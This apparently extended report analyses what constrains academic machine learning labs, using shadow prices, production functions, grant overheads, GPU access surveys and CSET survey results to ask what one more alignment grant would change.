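# What limits academic machine learning labs, and what one more alignment grant would change

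## What does it mean to say that something limits a lab's research?

An academic machine learning lab is a small university research group made up of one professor and the PhD students, postdocs (researchers with a doctorate, in temporary posts) and staff whom the professor supervises and funds. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Its experiments mostly consist of training such programs, or of running and probing programs that someone else has trained. Both require processing power, called compute, which researchers usually measure in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor (GPU) for one hour. Some academic labs do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, and to detect when they do not.

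Government agencies, charities and companies pay for this work through grants. What another grant achieves depends on what the lab lacks. A lab with idle GPUs and no students will use $200,000 very differently from one whose students have no GPUs, and a lab whose professor has no free time may do very little with it.

### Who does what

The professor chooses the broad questions, raises the money, recruits people and comments on their work. PhD students write most of the code and run most of the experiments. Postdocs pursue their own projects and often supervise students day to day. Some larger labs also employ engineers to keep the software and machines running.

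The professor's time is the hardest input to buy. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 professors at large US universities, who reported working about 49 hours a week on average. They spent 18.5 of those hours on research, about 18 on teaching and other duties, 7.5 on administration and 4.5 on fundraising. The survey covers every field, and engineering and mathematics make up only 17% of it, so a machine learning professor's week may look different. Still, the professor probably has about twenty hours a week for supervision and their own reading and writing.

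An hour of fundraising also brings in less money than it used to. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of US computer science, kept its total funding steady in fiscal year 2025 but made about 20% fewer new grants. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the share of proposals the NSF funded fell from 26% to 19%. At the new rate, a professor with average luck writes about five proposals for each grant, up from about four, and nobody reimburses the time spent on the rejected ones.

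### What a grant buys, and how fast

A grant to a lab pays mainly for people. The University of Vermont's *CEMS Graduate Support Details FY27* (2026), a budgeting guide for its engineering college, lists a minimum twelve-month stipend of $36,000 for a PhD student, plus 13% for benefits. Tuition is usually extra. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Student Compensation* page, from a computer science department, gives a more complete total of $65,879 for twelve months, though at 2020–21 prices.

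Neither figure includes overheads, which US rules call indirect costs. These are the university's charge for things that projects share, such as buildings, electricity and the payroll office. According to *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025), universities recover their fixed costs through a percentage on each grant because the US government mostly funds projects rather than institutions. Each university negotiates its own rate, generally between 30% and 70% (Congressional Research Service, *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research*, 2026).

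The overhead rate applies to salaries, supplies and travel, but not to equipment, tuition or fellowships (grants that pay a named student or postdoc, who can often take the money to any lab). A sample biomedical budget from the Association of American Universities has $450,000 in direct costs, of which $365,000 is subject to overhead. A 50% rate therefore adds $182,500, about 29% of the total including overhead. Such exemptions help explain why Azoulay and colleagues found that overhead payments from the US National Institutes of Health averaged 42% of direct costs, even though negotiated rates averaged 58%.

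For a machine learning lab, these rules make people more expensive relative to machines. At a 50% rate, the Vermont student costs a grant $61,020 a year before tuition: $36,000 in stipend, $4,680 in benefits and $20,340 in overhead. A GPU server priced at $61,020 costs the grant the same amount, with no overhead added. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Rates* page lists the threshold for this exemption as $10,000 per item since July 2026, up from $5,000. A large server exceeds that, but a cheap workstation may not. Rented cloud computing is not on the list of exemptions.

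In 2025 several federal agencies tried to cap the indirect cost rate at 15%. Congress and the courts blocked them, and in April 2026 the administration let its deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass (Rock-Torcivia, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*, 2026). A separate White House proposal would favour applicants with lower rates, all else being equal (Mondaq, *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules*, 2026). The White House cannot finalize that rule before mid-December 2026 (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026).

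Grant money also takes time to turn into research. US doctoral programmes mostly admit students once a year. Students apply around December, accept offers by mid-April and start in late summer. A grant that arrives in May has missed that round, so a new student will start about fifteen months later. The professor can move faster with students already in the department, for instance by taking one off teaching duties. Postdocs can start at any time of year, but advertising the post, interviewing and often getting a visa still take months. Buying a server means getting quotes or running a tender, waiting for delivery and finding a room with enough power and cooling. Cloud time is quicker to get, as are small allocations from ACCESS, an NSF programme that shares out time on research computers. Allen and Taufer note that large ACCESS requests go through competitive review.

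Such changes take time and money, which economists call adjustment costs. Because of these costs, a lab can be short of students one year and of something else the next, even if its budget stays the same.

### A lab that can finish 3.5 projects

An input is a binding constraint if having a little more of it, with the lab's other inputs unchanged, would raise the lab's output. An input's shadow price is the extra output that one more unit of it would allow. It is called a "shadow" price because the input may not be for sale at that price, or at all.

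Take an invented lab in which every project follows the same recipe: one researcher-year, 10,000 GPU-hours and 100 hours of supervision.

| Input | One project needs | The lab has | Enough for | One more unit adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 1 | 4 | 4 projects | nothing |
| GPU-hours | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6 projects | nothing |
| Supervision hours | 100 | 350 | 3.5 projects | 0.01 project |

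The lab completes as many projects as its scarcest input allows. That input is supervision, which limits the lab to 3.5 projects a year (the half is a project that finishes the year after). A fifth student would not raise that number, because the professor has no time to supervise a fifth project and the four current students already have time to spare. Another 10,000 GPU-hours would not raise it either, because 25,000 already go unused.

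Fifty more hours of supervision, about one a week, would bring the lab to four projects. The number of students would then also be a limit, so a fifth project would need both another student and more supervision. A shadow price therefore holds only over a certain range, which here is fifty hours.

The example also shows the difference between average and marginal value. Suppose the lab spends $700,000 a year, an average of one project per $200,000. This average is the figure a funder can most easily get from a lab's track record. The marginal value of a grant is the difference that one more grant makes. Another $200,000 for GPUs would produce no projects. If $20,000 could free fifty hours of the professor's time by reducing their teaching, it would produce half a project, which is five times the average return per dollar. A cash grant could pay for either, but compute credits (a grant of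 computing time) could be used only for computing.

### When the recipe can change

Real labs are more flexible than this. A professor who is short of time can pick projects that a senior student can run alone. A student with few GPUs can spend longer choosing which experiments to run, rather than trying them all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which is about companies, lists several ways around a shortage of compute, including extrapolating better from small experiments and switching to approaches that need less compute.

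Constraints are harder to see when researchers can choose projects that fit their resources. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked US AI researchers how often a lack of compute, data or people had made them reject, revise or abandon a project. That is a sensible test, but it misses projects that nobody considered. One respondent would have loved more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher like that can report few blocked projects even if they might do different work with more GPUs.

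Economists describe flexible recipes with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to compute and labour at AI companies. With supervision as a third input, it becomes:

$$Y = \left(a_L L^{\rho} + a_K K^{\rho} + a_S S^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

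*Y* is output, measured in projects. *L* is researchers' labour, *K* is compute and *S* is supervision, each measured by the number of projects it would support under the old recipe (4, 6 and 3.5 respectively). The three weights *a* add to 1 and set how much each input matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The symbol ρ is shorthand.

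As σ approaches zero, the formula turns back into the fixed recipe. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together. Bertolotti and colleagues use this form for funding and research time. Plenty of one input can make up for having none of another only when σ is above 1, where the inputs are called substitutes; below 1 they are called complements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that whether an input can become a bottleneck for an AI company depends on how complementary it is to the others.

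The shadow price of supervision is the slope of this function:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial S} = a_S \left(\frac{Y}{S}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

The formulas for labour and compute are the same, with *L* or *K* in place of *S*. As long as the lab has some of every input, none of these slopes is zero, so every input has a positive shadow price. If the weights are equal, the scarcest input has the highest shadow price.

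With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the example lab completes about 4.3 projects instead of 3.5, because its spare students and GPUs now add something to its output. At the margin, supervision adds 0.50 projects per 100 hours, labour 0.38 per researcher-year and compute 0.17 per 10,000 GPU-hours. Extra compute now helps, but even unlimited GPUs would raise the lab's total only to 5.6 projects.

Those three numbers aren't enough to decide what to buy, because the units have different prices. If a researcher-year costs $80,000 and a GPU-hour costs $2 (both invented), then at the margin $100,000 adds about 0.5 projects if spent on students and 0.8 if spent on compute. Compute is the better buy even though the lab has more of it, relative to the recipe, than of anything else. In a case like this, output per extra dollar is a better guide to spending than which input is the bottleneck.

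Much therefore depends on σ, and nobody has a good estimate of it for universities. Whitfill and Wu have 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measure compute as raw processing power, they get a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they count how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, they get −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean almost no substitution. The data are rough (Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute), and the companies are very different from a lab with four students. The contrast may still apply to academic labs, in which case a lab whose questions small models can answer could substitute thought for GPUs much more easily than one that has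 to study the largest models. This inference matters for alignment, where some questions concern only the most capable systems.

*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) describes work by Smith that relates universities' academic output to their computing capacity and the cost of the staff who run it. These are correlations, which don't establish that computing or staffing limits research, because a rich university will tend to have more computers, more support staff and more papers whether or not one causes another.

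Compute is now two different inputs to research. GPUs can run experiments, or they can run AI systems that do part of a researcher's job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the second use as a substitute for human labour on tasks that AI can perform, and notes that compute for experiments may instead be a strong complement to labour. A lab could therefore have enough compute for one use but too little for the other.

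Bertolotti and colleagues instead asked professors directly about hypothetical trades. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra $1 of research funding, and $68 of salary for one hour less of administration, which makes the hour worth about as much as $680 of grant money. This comparison is rough because the two medians may describe different people, professors may spend the freed hour resting instead of doing research, and nobody actually had to pay. Still, it suggests that professors across academic science as a whole value time highly relative to research funding.

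### What would have happened anyway

A shadow price gives the value of an extra input, but a grant may not supply an extra input. Suppose a funder pays for three students, Ana, Ben and Chloe, to do alignment research for a year in a lab with plenty of supervision. Without the grant, Ana would have done the same project on the professor's federal money, Ben would have worked on computer vision in the same lab, and Chloe would have left for a company job outside research.

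Ana's case is displacement, because the grant replaces money that would have supported the same work anyway. Ben's is redirection, because he moves from one subject to another and the total amount of research stays the same. Only Chloe's year adds to both alignment research and the total. Additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant, so its size depends on what the funder wants to increase. Two of the three years, Ben's and Chloe's, are additional for a funder who wants more alignment research, but only Chloe's is for one who wants more science of any kind. This count leaves out the federal money that Ana no longer needs, which the professor will spend on something else that is also part of the grant's effect.

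More spending does not always produce more research. In the 3.5-project lab with its fixed recipe, a grant could fund a fifth student whom no one else would have funded, and the lab would still finish 3.5 projects.

### One lab and the whole field

A lab that is short of students can hire one from another lab, but this doesn't add a student to the field. Suppose one of the four students in the 3.5-project lab leaves for a lab with supervision to spare. The old lab drops to 3 projects and the new one gains a whole project, so the field gains half a project. If the old lab had been running four projects, it would have lost a whole one, and the field would have gained nothing. A grant that helps one lab recruit can therefore look very effective to that lab while doing little for the field.

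The same holds for anything in fixed supply. When one lab gets more time on a shared national computer, other labs get less, at least until someone builds a bigger machine. When an agency's budget is flat, a better proposal can change which lab gets the money but not the total. Cloud computing is different because a university lab is a tiny customer in a very large market and can buy more without leaving other labs short.

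Over several years, even the supply of students can grow if people want to enter and someone has room for them. In the US, the number of newly admitted doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Yet between 2022 and 2025, the association's count of applications to computing PhD programmes rose from 15,469 to 29,071 for international applicants and from 4,444 to 6,419 for domestic ones. One person can apply to many departments, so these are not counts of people, but they make it unlikely that the intake shrank because too few people wanted to come.

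## How much computing power do academic labs have?

The compute divide is the gap in computing power between companies and universities, and among universities. It looks very wide for training the largest AI models but narrower for ordinary research papers, which usually need a few GPUs for a few months.

### Who trains the largest models

Universities used to train most of the largest machine learning models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. It counts a model as large if its compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers were training about 81% of large models. Of the 23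 models released that year with more than a billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

The academic share now seems even lower. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, found none from academia. This count includes models of every size, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

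But most academic papers don't involve training a record-sized model. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

Academics also turned to models that companies had already trained. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Running or adjusting a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Many alignment labs study how existing models behave, so they probably depend on such releases at least as much as other labs.

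### What one researcher can use

In July 2021, before ChatGPT, an early survey asked 312 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text and speech, how many GPUs they had access to (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*). Of the 229 who gave a number, 62% had access to fewer than eight. Fifteen people, with more than 100 each, accounted for 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey.

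Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than academics did, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues concluded that a few extreme cases, rather than industry as a whole, had much more compute. This is fairly weak evidence against a divide between industry and academia, because a survey of this size can easily miss a real difference between groups when 15 people have most of the GPUs.

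For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed only academics and asked more detailed questions. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions responded in April 2024, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre GPU from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's computing at 3 out of 5 or lower.

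Of the respondents, 85% said they had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through social media and word of mouth, so people unhappy with their access to GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Students may also not know how much their professor could spend if they asked.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures, using the hardware reported in 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper, it multiplies the number of GPUs by the maximum speed of each one. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, a nearly 14-fold increase. The 2025 figure is about the combined maximum speed of four A100s, the data-centre GPUs that preceded the H100.

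Most of the increase came from faster chips and from more papers using three to eight GPUs. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, a rate that would multiply it about 4,000-fold in five years. The comparison is loose because training compute also depends on how long the hardware runs, but it shows how a lab can have much better GPUs than in 2020 and still be further behind.

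The true academic median may be lower than Chen and colleagues' figure, because their sample includes company papers, which tend to report more hardware. Reporting is also incomplete. Even in 2025, only 49% of papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. For some papers, researchers use no local GPUs and instead pay a company to run its model and send back the answers, so that compute shows up as spending and is missing from GPU counts.

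### What a typical paper costs

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best basis for a cost estimate. It covers 5,889 papers about foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots) that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs and had five authors.

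Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, some from outside the original collection. The median project took 123 days and the average one 161, and a median of four people worked on or guided it. For 140 papers, they could compare the author's answer with the published number. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these cases, and fewer in 15%. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs had run experiments left out of the paper.

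The survey included a question about how long the GPUs ran, but Hao and colleagues don't give a typical total, so any estimate has to assume one. Four GPUs running day and night for 123 days would use 11,808 GPU-hours. But students also spend time writing code, reading results and fixing mistakes. If the GPUs are busy a quarter of the time, the total is 2,952 GPU-hours.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that this is a reasonable order of magnitude. Training the models in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) took an estimated 1,872 GPU-hours. The GPU-hours listed in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) add up to about 1,570. These two papers are not a representative sample, and others use far more or far less.

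The rest of the estimate rests on these assumptions:

- A GPU-hour costs $2. This is close to the $1.86 implied by Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 figure of about $650,000 to reserve eight A100s from Amazon for five years. Prices change quickly, and renting by the hour usually costs more.
- The university adds 50% overhead to cloud computing, which brings the cost to $3.
- One PhD student works on the project full time and another half time, each costing the grant $61,020 a year, as in the Vermont example.
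- Tuition, the professor's time and the fourth contributor's time cost nothing.

| How much of the time the four GPUs are busy | GPU-hours | Compute | Labour | Compute as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2,952 | $8,900 | $30,800 | 22% |
| Half | 5,904 | $17,700 | $30,800 | 36% |
| All | 11,808 | $35,400 | $30,800 | 53% |

In the first case, labour costs about three and a half times as much as compute. The two would cost the same at a rental price of about $7 per GPU-hour, before overhead. The labour figure is probably too low, because it counts professors and tuition as free.

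Labs that own their hardware can pay less. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 in 2024. Spread over five years of constant use, that comes to about $0.57 per GPU-hour, with no overhead because the machine counts as equipment. The 2,952 GPU-hours would then cost about $1,700, or $3,400 if the machine sat idle half the time. Electricity and someone to look after the machine would cost extra.

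The mean number of GPUs in Hao and colleagues' papers was 46, more than a typical project used, because a few projects used enormous numbers. With 46 GPUs and the other assumptions unchanged, compute would cost about $100,000, more than three times as much as labour. Pre-training projects, which train a model from scratch on a large dataset, used significantly more GPUs than projects that adjusted or ran an existing model.

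These numbers also cover only projects that someone had the resources to finish, so they don't show what labs would have done with more computing power. A lab with four GPUs will mostly publish papers that need four GPUs, even if it would have done different work with forty.

### From four desktop GPUs to 1,144

One professor in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey worked at a US liberal arts college that had no computing cluster but had a desktop computer with four RTX 3090 gaming GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long such a setup and better ones would take to train models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They timed a few training steps on each machine under many combinations of settings, then multiplied the fastest time per step by the number of steps in a full run.

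| Hardware | Approximate price in 2024 | Pythia with 1 billion parameters | Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 RTX 3090s | $13,000 | 77 days | 1,769 days |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 days | 170 days |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 days | 32 days |

The smaller model is within reach of a patient lab with A100s. The larger one would take the college nearly five years.

Memory matters as well as speed. No single GPU of any type tested had enough memory to hold the 6.9-billion-parameter model and the extra numbers that training has to store. Splitting a model across GPUs requires fast connections between them, and 41% of the survey's respondents said their cluster could not link several machines for one job. Another thousand hours on separate GPUs may not help such a lab train a model that needs sixteen GPUs at once.

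The Kempner Institute at Harvard, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, is at the other end of the range. It announced an expansion of its cluster to 1,144 GPUs, due for completion in spring 2026 (John, 2026, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). One project can reserve nearly 400 of Nvidia's H200s, a successor to the H100, while everyone else keeps using the remaining GPUs. Reserving them for a month provides almost 290,000 GPU-hours, about a hundred times as many as were used for the typical paper above. According to Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, a project of that size would tie up the whole cluster at most other institutions for months.

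The cluster serves a whole research community, so no single lab has 1,144 GPUs. But a Kempner lab and the liberal arts professor are both "academic", and an average of the two would describe neither. A $20,000 compute grant could greatly expand what the professor can do, while at Harvard it would pay for about one day of that large reservation, at $2 per GPU-hour and without overhead.

### Free and subsidised computing

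Labs without enough GPUs of their own can apply for time on shared machines. In the US the main route is the NSF's ACCESS programme. Allen and Taufer report that it has served more than 2,000 institutions. The current NSF award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a newer programme specifically for AI. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre is working out how a permanent version of NAIRR will operate, so nobody yet knows how much computing time an ordinary lab will get.

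The pilot's machines are large, but AI projects have only part of their time. According to *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the machines' combined power is roughly that of 5,000 H100s. AI projects had access to about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one machine in a cluster and may hold several GPUs). If each is counted as one GPU-hour, that is enough for about 1,100 typical papers. Harvard's 1,144 GPUs could deliver about 10 million GPU-hours in a year of constant use. The comparison is rough because a node-hour can include several GPU-hours, but one university institute's cluster is evidently not small beside the national pilot.

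Private donations can also be large. In May 2026 the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, disclosed in a filing that it was buying computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave and giving it to universities and other nonprofit institutes. CNA's *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave* reports that the foundation valued the donation at $108.3 million so far. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 54 million GPU-hours. Nvidia also planned to offer some recipients free help from its engineers, which could matter to labs that have nobody to run large jobs. By December the foundation had committed to renting $350 million of computing from CoreWeave, according to CFi.CN's *黄仁勋基金会3.5亿算力订单曝光 CoreWeave反弹潜力获关注* (2026).

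India's government offers researchers, students and startups GPUs at reduced prices through the IndiaAI Mission. But Ram Kumar Kakani, the vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told the newspaper Mint that academia's share of the subsidised computing had been very small. Universities said they needed more predictable access, especially for long projects. Kakani suggested attaching a set number of GPU-hours to every grant from the national research foundation.

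In India, the Manipal Institute of Technology in Bengaluru has eight GPUs for all its students and researchers who work on AI. Cochin University of Science and Technology has 24 A100s, which researchers from elsewhere can pay to use. RV University is considering sharing machines with its neighbours, partly because the machines sit idle when a campus closes for the night.

### Who gets the time, and how long they wait

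On most university clusters, a student submits a job, which is a program and a request for, say, four GPUs for two days. Scheduling software starts the job when enough GPUs are free. It often gives priority to groups that have used the cluster little in recent weeks, or that paid for part of it. Large jobs tend to wait longer because many GPUs have to be free at once.

One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that waits could reach two to three days, and another said that they were much longer before conference deadlines. These are two people's experiences, not averages. But even a moderate wait can slow research in which each experiment depends on the last. If each experiment waits two days to start and takes one day to run, a student can finish only a third as many as they could without the wait. A student with several independent experiments loses less, because the experiments can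 wait in the queue at the same time.

National programmes require researchers to apply before they can join the queue. ACCESS awards credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top research tier in the US classification, made up about 71% of the users of these national resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. The average R1 user therefore got only about 1.2 times as much time as the average user elsewhere, so R1 universities used most of the time mainly because they had most of the users. People at smaller universities may not know about the programme, may lack staff to help them apply, or may do less research that needs a supercomputer.

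### Why a gap in compute doesn't prove a bottleneck

None of these figures shows that compute is what limits academic labs. A lab can have a thousandth as many GPUs as a company and still have its next paper delayed by something else, such as a professor who hasn't read the draft.

Part of the gap exists because academics do different work. Besiroglu and colleagues list a lack of money among its causes, but also note that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. They mention a shortage of engineers too. Running hundreds of GPUs together takes specialised skill that a PhD student working alone may not have. More GPUs would not help that student much until somebody could teach them the skill.

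The number of GPUs people have is also a poor guide to whether they feel short of them. In Lee and colleagues' survey, researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet they seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. Perhaps they chose projects that suited their hardware.

It is harder to tell why so few academics have any cloud budget. At $3 per GPU-hour including overhead, the $61,020 that pays for one student for a year would buy about 20,000 GPU-hours, enough for nearly seven typical papers. If compute were by far the scarcest input, one might expect more professors to hire one fewer student and rent GPUs instead. Most professors may value the student more, but it is also possible that the grant's budget is fixed, that the university's own cluster is cheaper, or that the professor has already promised the student funding.

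Two surveys provide direct evidence that many researchers want more compute. In 2021, 57% of Lee and colleagues' respondents said that a lack of compute had stopped them from running experiments important to a project in the past year. In 2024, most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed said they would have run experiments that needed more compute if they had had the hardware. Extra compute would probably have been of some use to these researchers, but neither survey included a question about whether they would have gained more from another student or an extra hour a week with their professor.

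## What do researchers say holds their projects back?

In the summer of 2022, CSET asked US AI researchers to compare their needs for compute, people and data. Respondents more often gave up projects for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, but those who already used a lot of compute worried most about running short of it. *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023) gives the full results, and Gelles and colleagues summarize them. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

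### Who answered

CSET gathered email addresses for 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most of them were academics, so CSET added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. It sent most of the surveys in June 2022 and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

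Most of the figures below combine all these groups. Gelles and colleagues found few differences between academics and industry researchers in what constrained them, so combining the groups matters less.

### What they would buy with more money

CSET asked each respondent about their project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. For that project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

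This is weak evidence about what limits research, because an input can be important even when more of it would add little. Students are essential to the 3.5-project lab described earlier, but a fifth student would add nothing. Also, probably few researchers would say that their best work required no particular skill.

Another question came closer to measuring the shadow price of each resource, meaning the value of having a little more of it. It asked what respondents would spend the extra money on first if the budget for their current or most recent project doubled. About 52% said they would hire people, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

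Even this result has problems. CSET's survey offered separate options for hiring researchers and for hiring programmers or engineers, and Gelles and colleagues combined them. Many academics may also have given compute a lower priority because their project didn't have to pay for it. 82% of academics used computers on their own institution's premises, and 46% used nothing else. A professor with free access to a university cluster might hire a student first even if the cluster's queue is what slows the lab down, particularly if the lab can't pay for priority.

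CSET also asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how often over the previous two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. The table shows which shortages they reported more often, where the difference was statistically significant.

| Change of plan | Data or compute? | Researchers or compute? | Data or researchers? |
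|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a project | Data | Researchers | No clear difference |
| Revising a project | Data | No clear difference | Data |
| Abandoning a project | Data | Researchers | No clear difference |

Compute was less often a reason to give up a project, and 43% of respondents had never rejected one because they didn't have enough. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason. A shortage of compute may therefore affect how researchers do a project more than whether they do it. A student with too few GPUs can test a smaller model, but may have nothing to test without usable data. We can't tell from these answers how much research was lost, because a revision could be anything from dropping a minor experiment to giving up the main question.

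"Researcher availability" is a vague category. A project might lack a researcher because nobody suitable applied, because the professor couldn't afford to hire anyone, or because everyone in the lab was already busy. A grant for salaries would solve the second problem but not necessarily the others.

### The people who worry most about compute

Respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive project worried more about having enough compute to contribute to AI research in future. Academics near the top of the range were the most worried, although the differences between academia and industry were not significant. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans because they lacked compute and, according to CSET's summary, to have made compute their top budget priority.

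Musser discussed two explanations at CSET's May 2023 webinar *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI*. One is that everyone wants to do compute-intensive work but only some people have the hardware. The other is that researchers choose different kinds of work, and some kinds benefit much more from extra compute. Musser thought the survey supported the second, since the people with the least compute were not the ones asking for more.

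If so, offering everyone free compute would mostly attract researchers who already use a lot of it, and could widen the gap between them and other researchers. Gelles and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about large public computing programmes. But a funder who cares more about total output than equal access might not mind. Heavy users may be the researchers who would add the most with another 10,000 GPU-hours, though their worrying about compute doesn't prove this.

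CSET also gave respondents a list of five things the government could provide and asked which would be useful. Grant funding was the most popular choice (325 people), followed by compute (268), data (238), technical staff (148), and guidelines, standards or frameworks (124).

Researchers gave up projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute, yet more of them wanted the government to provide compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers value flexibility. A grant can pay for almost anything and compute can run any experiment, but a government dataset is useful only to researchers whose question it fits. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said that many researchers wanted money to spend as they saw fit, without bureaucracy. Some worried that government machines would become obsolete or be difficult to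 use. One respondent said that moving work to a new system would require technical staff.

This doesn't show that cash is worth more to a lab than compute that costs the same. The question didn't include dollar amounts, and people who chose grants may have planned to spend them on GPUs.

### Would the other 98% have answered differently?

If everyone on CSET's lists received the survey, only about 1.7% answered, even counting partial responses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey of AI researchers gives response rates of 15% for that survey in 2023 and 4% for one by O'Donovan and colleagues.

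Musser replied at the webinar that many of the addresses came from old papers, so some invitations probably reached accounts that nobody read any more. Musser also argued that the number of responses mattered much more than the rate, and believed the survey was the second-largest of AI researchers at the time.

The first reply is reasonable, but the second addresses only part of the problem. With 410 responses, chance would usually move a figure near 50% by no more than about five percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 52% and a fifth. More responses would shrink that margin, but wouldn't correct the bias if the people who answered had different needs from those who didn't.

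If equal numbers of the researchers on the lists would have put hiring first and compute first, the survey's result would require the hiring group to have been about 2.6 times as likely to respond as the compute group. That is a large difference, but a possible one when so few people respond. The bias could also plausibly run the other way, because people who are short of GPUs have more reason to fill in a survey about compute.

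CSET checked its results by adding 47 responses it had collected by sharing the survey through its networks. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the online collection of the survey's materials, reports that this changed none of the core results. That is only mildly reassuring, since those 47 people aren't a random sample either.

Musser also said academic respondents were spread fairly evenly across universities of different rank. The paper's breakdown of email domains does show a broad spread, with 35% from universities in the world's top 50 and 32% from those ranked below 200. However, Gelles and colleagues say they looked at the addresses of everyone who "was invited, started, or completed the survey", so the breakdown may partly describe people who never replied.

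Outside researchers can't settle the matter by reanalysing the answers. CSET published its questions and code, but its ethics approval didn't allow it to release the raw data.

### Projects that nobody considers

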